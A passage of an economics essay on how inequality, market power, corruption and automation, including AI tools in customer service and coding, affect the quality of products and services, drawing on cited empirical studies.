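basic quality = θ_poor − (n_rich ÷ n_poor) × (θ_rich − θ_poor)

where n is the number of customers in each group. The number of rich customers therefore matters as much as how rich they are. If there were only one rich customer for every hundred others, that customer's taste for quality would have to be 104 to spoil the basic version as much as an equally large group with a taste of 5 does. Premise 2 mostly concerns fortunes at the very top, and a few thousand billionaires are too few to affect how a company designs a washing machine. A growing gap between the comfortable half of the population and the other half would matter more.

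Richer customers also lose under monopoly. Their gain falls from 12.5 each under competition to 3, while the poorer customers' gain falls from 8 to nothing. The richer group therefore loses more money, although the poorer group is the one that gets a worse product.

With software, even the best version can fall below the efficient quality. Suppose the firm pays q²/2 once to develop its best version, of quality q, and can then copy it for free. With one customer of each type, the efficient quality is 4 + 5 = 9, because both can use the same program. The monopolist would make the most money by selling both a program of quality 8.

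### Does it happen?

A firm with strong rivals can't easily degrade its basic version, because customers would buy a rival's. *IneQuality* (Bornstein and Peter, 2026) extends Mussa and Rosen's model to a whole economy in which firms compete. Bornstein and Peter find that only firms with a lot of market power degrade their cheap products. Their examples include British railways, where by the early 1840s more than a hundred companies each had a monopoly on their own line.

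Bornstein and Peter fitted the model to the American economy of 2022. In the model, market power leaves low-income households 4.8% worse off than they would be in an efficient economy, and high-income households 2.0% better off. The rich gain because firms cut the price of their best products to stop rich customers switching to cheaper ones, and because some of the labour that would have gone into good cheap products goes into expensive ones instead. If firms could sell to rich and poor separately, so that nobody could trade down, market power would leave both groups only 0.3% worse off. Bornstein and Peter attribute 0.9 percentage points of the gap between rich and poor to the rise in concentration since 1980.

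These figures come from a model, but one of its predictions can be tested. If dominant firms lower the quality of their cheap products, poorer shoppers should go elsewhere. In American grocery data, the largest firm in a typical market has a share about 4% higher among high-income households than among low-income ones, and the gap more than doubles in markets one standard deviation more concentrated. This is consistent with the prediction, but the data don't measure product quality, and a firm might also dominate a market because it has a premium brand that richer people like.

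Crawford and Shum (2007), in *Monopoly Quality Degradation and Regulation in Cable Television*, estimated that American cable companies degraded their service by at least 11% to 45% of the quality they offered. Companies under local regulation charged more but offered better quality per dollar. Crawford and Shum calculated the degradation with Mussa and Rosen's model, so their estimate can't be used to confirm the model.

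A later study, *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets* (Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, 2019), reached almost the opposite conclusion. It found that between 1997 and 2006 the quality of cable television was 23% to 55% higher, and prices 33% to 74% higher, than would have been best for society. Cable companies would have degraded their service if they hadn't had to compete with satellite companies for the viewers who cared most about quality. That competition led them to sell large, expensive bundles, when the average customer would have been better off with smaller, cheaper ones.

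If Mussa and Rosen are right, premises 3 and 4 are unnecessary. Unequal incomes and market power are enough to worsen the products that poorer people buy, even if the market power came from an invention and politicians had nothing to do with it.

### Who gets the new products

Inequality also affects what firms invent. Jaravel (2018), in *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, used barcode records of American shopping from 2004 to 2015. New products made up almost 10% of what the richest fifth of households spent and about 8% of what the poorest fifth spent. Products being discontinued made up about 2% of spending for both groups.

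The prices of products that stayed on the shelves rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest, or about 7% over the period. The gap was 0.88 points a year when Jaravel also counted the value of new products. He attributes more than half of it to growth in richer households' spending, which led firms to launch more products for them. The extra competition pushed down the prices of similar products. For example, organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7% more in 2015. Cheaper organic food slowed the rise in the official food price index, and with it the annual increase in food stamps, although most people on food stamps don't buy organic food.

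To check that demand came first, Jaravel looked at which groups were growing, such as particular age groups and regions, and what they had bought at the start. Where this growth made demand rise one percentage point faster, prices rose 0.42 percentage points a year more slowly.

Poorer households also gained from new products, but they gained less. The data cover at most about 13% of household spending, and across everything people buy, the inflation gap was about half as large. Jaravel measured prices and variety, assuming that a product with the same barcode keeps the same quality.

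The economist Friedrich Hayek (1960) argued in *The Common Sense of Progress* that poorer people could afford cars, refrigerators and flights only because richer people had first bought them as luxuries, and so had paid for the experiments behind them. On this view, inequality such as the richest fifth's lead improves the products that everyone will eventually buy.

The history of consumer goods fits this quite well. About 1% of American households owned a car in 1908, when Ford introduced the Model T, and half owned one by 1924. Refrigerators went from 1% to 50% of households in about 13 years, and televisions did so in five.

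But Hayek thought the argument could fail if income groups were separated by great gaps instead of forming a fairly continuous ladder. He also wrote that a society would be no better than an equal one if the first to rise used political power to keep others down. So his defence of inequality works only if premise 3 is false, or at least weak.

Foellmi, Wuergler and Zweimüller (2013), in *The Macroeconomics of Model T*, model the two kinds of invention that Hayek's account requires: inventing a luxury, and finding a cheap way to mass-produce it, usually at lower quality. In their model, a wider gap between rich and poor raises the price that the rich will pay for new luxuries, so inventors work more on luxuries and less on mass production, and poorer buyers wait longer for their version. A firm that already sells the luxury has less reason than an outsider to launch the cheap version, because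 it would be competing with itself, so the cheap version arrives later in a market that keeps outsiders out.

In an earlier model, from Foellmi and Zweimüller (2006), *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations*, inequality increases innovation overall, because higher prices for new products encourage it more than smaller mass markets discourage it. Yurko (2011), in *How does income inequality affect market outcomes in vertically differentiated markets?*, also finds that when firms can enter freely, greater inequality attracts more of them, and they compete harder on quality.

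Trade data don't show which effect is larger. Ciani (2021), in *Income inequality and the quality of imports*, studied Bulgarian manufacturers' exports from 2001 to 2006 and found that quality was 0.97% lower when inequality in the buying country was one standard deviation higher. He treated a product as better if it sold more than others at the same price. But Flach and Janeba (2016), in *Income inequality and export prices*, found that exporters charged higher prices in more unequal countries, except the richest ones. Higher prices may reflect better goods or only higher profit margins. Even if Ciani is right, most shoppers wouldn't notice a 1% difference in quality.

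### Bribes and falling buildings

Corruption can lower quality without changing who controls the market. Suppose a sound house costs £100,000 to build, and one with too little steel costs £90,000 plus a £2,000 bribe to the inspector. Buyers can't see the steel inside the walls. If twenty builders compete on price, houses will sell for about £92,000 and the honest builders will go out of business. Competition makes the problem worse, contrary to premise 5.

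Ambraseys and Bilham (2011), in *Corruption kills*, looked for this effect in earthquakes. A magnitude 7 earthquake killed at least tens of thousands of people in Haiti in 2010, while one of the same size in New Zealand killed nobody. Poor countries are usually more corrupt, so they estimated how corrupt each country would be expected to be for its income and identified those that were more corrupt than that. About 83% of deaths from collapsing buildings in earthquakes between 1980 and 2010 happened in those countries.

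This is striking but weak evidence of cause. Ambraseys and Bilham admit that they can't fully separate corruption from poverty, and that their figures have no predictive value. The 83% also depends on where earthquakes happen. If 83% of the people living near dangerous faults were in such countries, we would expect the same figure even if corruption did no harm. A few disasters account for much of the total, and estimates of the death toll in Haiti alone range from under 85,000 to 300,000. Finally, a building's strength depends on how corrupt the country was when it was built, but the corruption index started only in 1995. Ambraseys and Bilham assumed that scores for the previous fifteen years would have been similar.

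An experiment in India gives much better evidence, though about drivers rather than products. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues (2006), in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?*, followed 822 people applying for a driving licence in New Delhi. They randomly assigned some to a bonus for getting a licence quickly, some to free driving lessons, and the rest to neither. Later they gave the applicants a surprise driving test.

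*Obtaining a Driver's License in India* (2007 version) found that people in both the bonus group and the lesson group were more likely to get a licence than those left alone. Lessons helped, so driving skill still had some effect. But the bonus group more often paid extra and more often got licences without being able to drive. They paid agents, never officials directly, and when the researchers approached agents, they found that agents could get a customer out of the driving test. Because the bonus was assigned at random, the difference can't be explained by the bonus group being more inclined to pay bribes. The experiment doesn't show how many accidents followed.

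Workplace safety can also suffer when firms have political connections. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly listed Chinese industrial companies, counting a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a senior government post. NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* reports that from 2008 to 2013, connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. In a company with 10,000 workers, that is a death about every 14 months instead of about every four years. Fisman and Wang's preferred estimate is that the death rate is two to three times as high at connected companies.

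Dangerous companies may hire former officials because they expect to need protection, so the connections may not cause the deaths. However, the link was weaker in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to get promoted, which suggests that lax enforcement explains part of the link. Hiring a former official is often legal, so the practice is closer to lawful influence than to bribery. A dangerous factory can also make safe products, so the deaths are not direct evidence of worse product quality.

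All this evidence concerns officials who fail to enforce rules, not captured legislation. That makes it more relevant to concerns about the effects of inequality, because the cross-country studies of inequality also mostly measure everyday corruption. Unequal wealth might increase bribery, and bribery might lower quality, without any law or market changing. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, as in the earlier illustration, a four-link chain that ends this way would have a 24% chance of holding, compared with 17% for the original five-link chain. But corruption is also common in some fairly equal countries, and unsafe buildings there can't be blamed on concentrated wealth.

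### Machines that do the job better, or worse

Automation affects quality before it affects anyone's share of income, because a machine and the person it replaces rarely do a job equally well. Machines are usually more consistent. Ford's assembly line needed interchangeable parts, which also made them easy to replace. The Model T was worse than the luxury cars of its day, but most of its buyers had never owned a car, so for them it was an improvement.

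AI has had similar effects on some office work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved 15% more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and gave better answers. The best agents became only slightly faster, and their answers got slightly worse.

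Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) describes an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. Some were interviewed by a human recruiter and some by an AI voice agent, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Those interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. The AI interviews seem to have produced more useful information.

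Other studies found losses that took longer to appear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), by Hao He and colleagues, compared about 800 open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that didn't. The projects using Cursor grew faster for a short time, but their code became more complicated and stayed that way, and automatic checks continued to flag more problems in it. The projects adopted Cursor in 2024 and early 2025, and AI models have since become much better at programming.

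People can also get worse at work they share with a machine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

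The best-known case of automation lowering quality is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had promoted an AI assistant that did the work of 700 customer-service staff. Sequoia Capital, a Klarna investor, reported in *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that the assistant got better results than the human staff had. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Siemiatkowski had changed his mind. He said the company had paid too much attention to cost, and "what you end up having is lower quality". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna began a trial of human agents working remotely and promised that customers could always reach a person.

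When Klarna announced the assistant in February 2024, it reported that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Siemiatkowski gave no figures when he later admitted that quality had fallen, so it isn't clear by how much. Klarna kept using automation, still wasn't replacing most employees who left, and hired the new agents as freelancers.

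Klarna may have reconsidered because it has competitors. Suppose a company handles 1,000 complaints a month, and a chatbot would save it £3,500 but leave 100 more customers unhappy. If half of those customers would leave for a rival, and each is worth £100, the company would lose £5,000 by using the chatbot, so it keeps its staff. If it has few rivals and only a fifth would leave, it would lose £2,000, so the chatbot is profitable. A company may therefore adopt a chatbot that worsens service in a concentrated market but reject it in a competitive one. This supports premise 5, but here automation worsens service directly, without first having to make anyone richer.

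A company with market power could also offer the chatbot to everyone and a person to those who pay more. It would then have the same reason as Mussa and Rosen's monopolist to leave the chatbot worse than it needs to be. Hayek gave personal services as an example of a luxury that could never reach everybody, and thought progress would take them away from the rich too, presumably because rising wages make servants expensive. If automation instead holds wages down while income from capital grows, the rich could afford more human attention than before, and everyone else would get chatbots.
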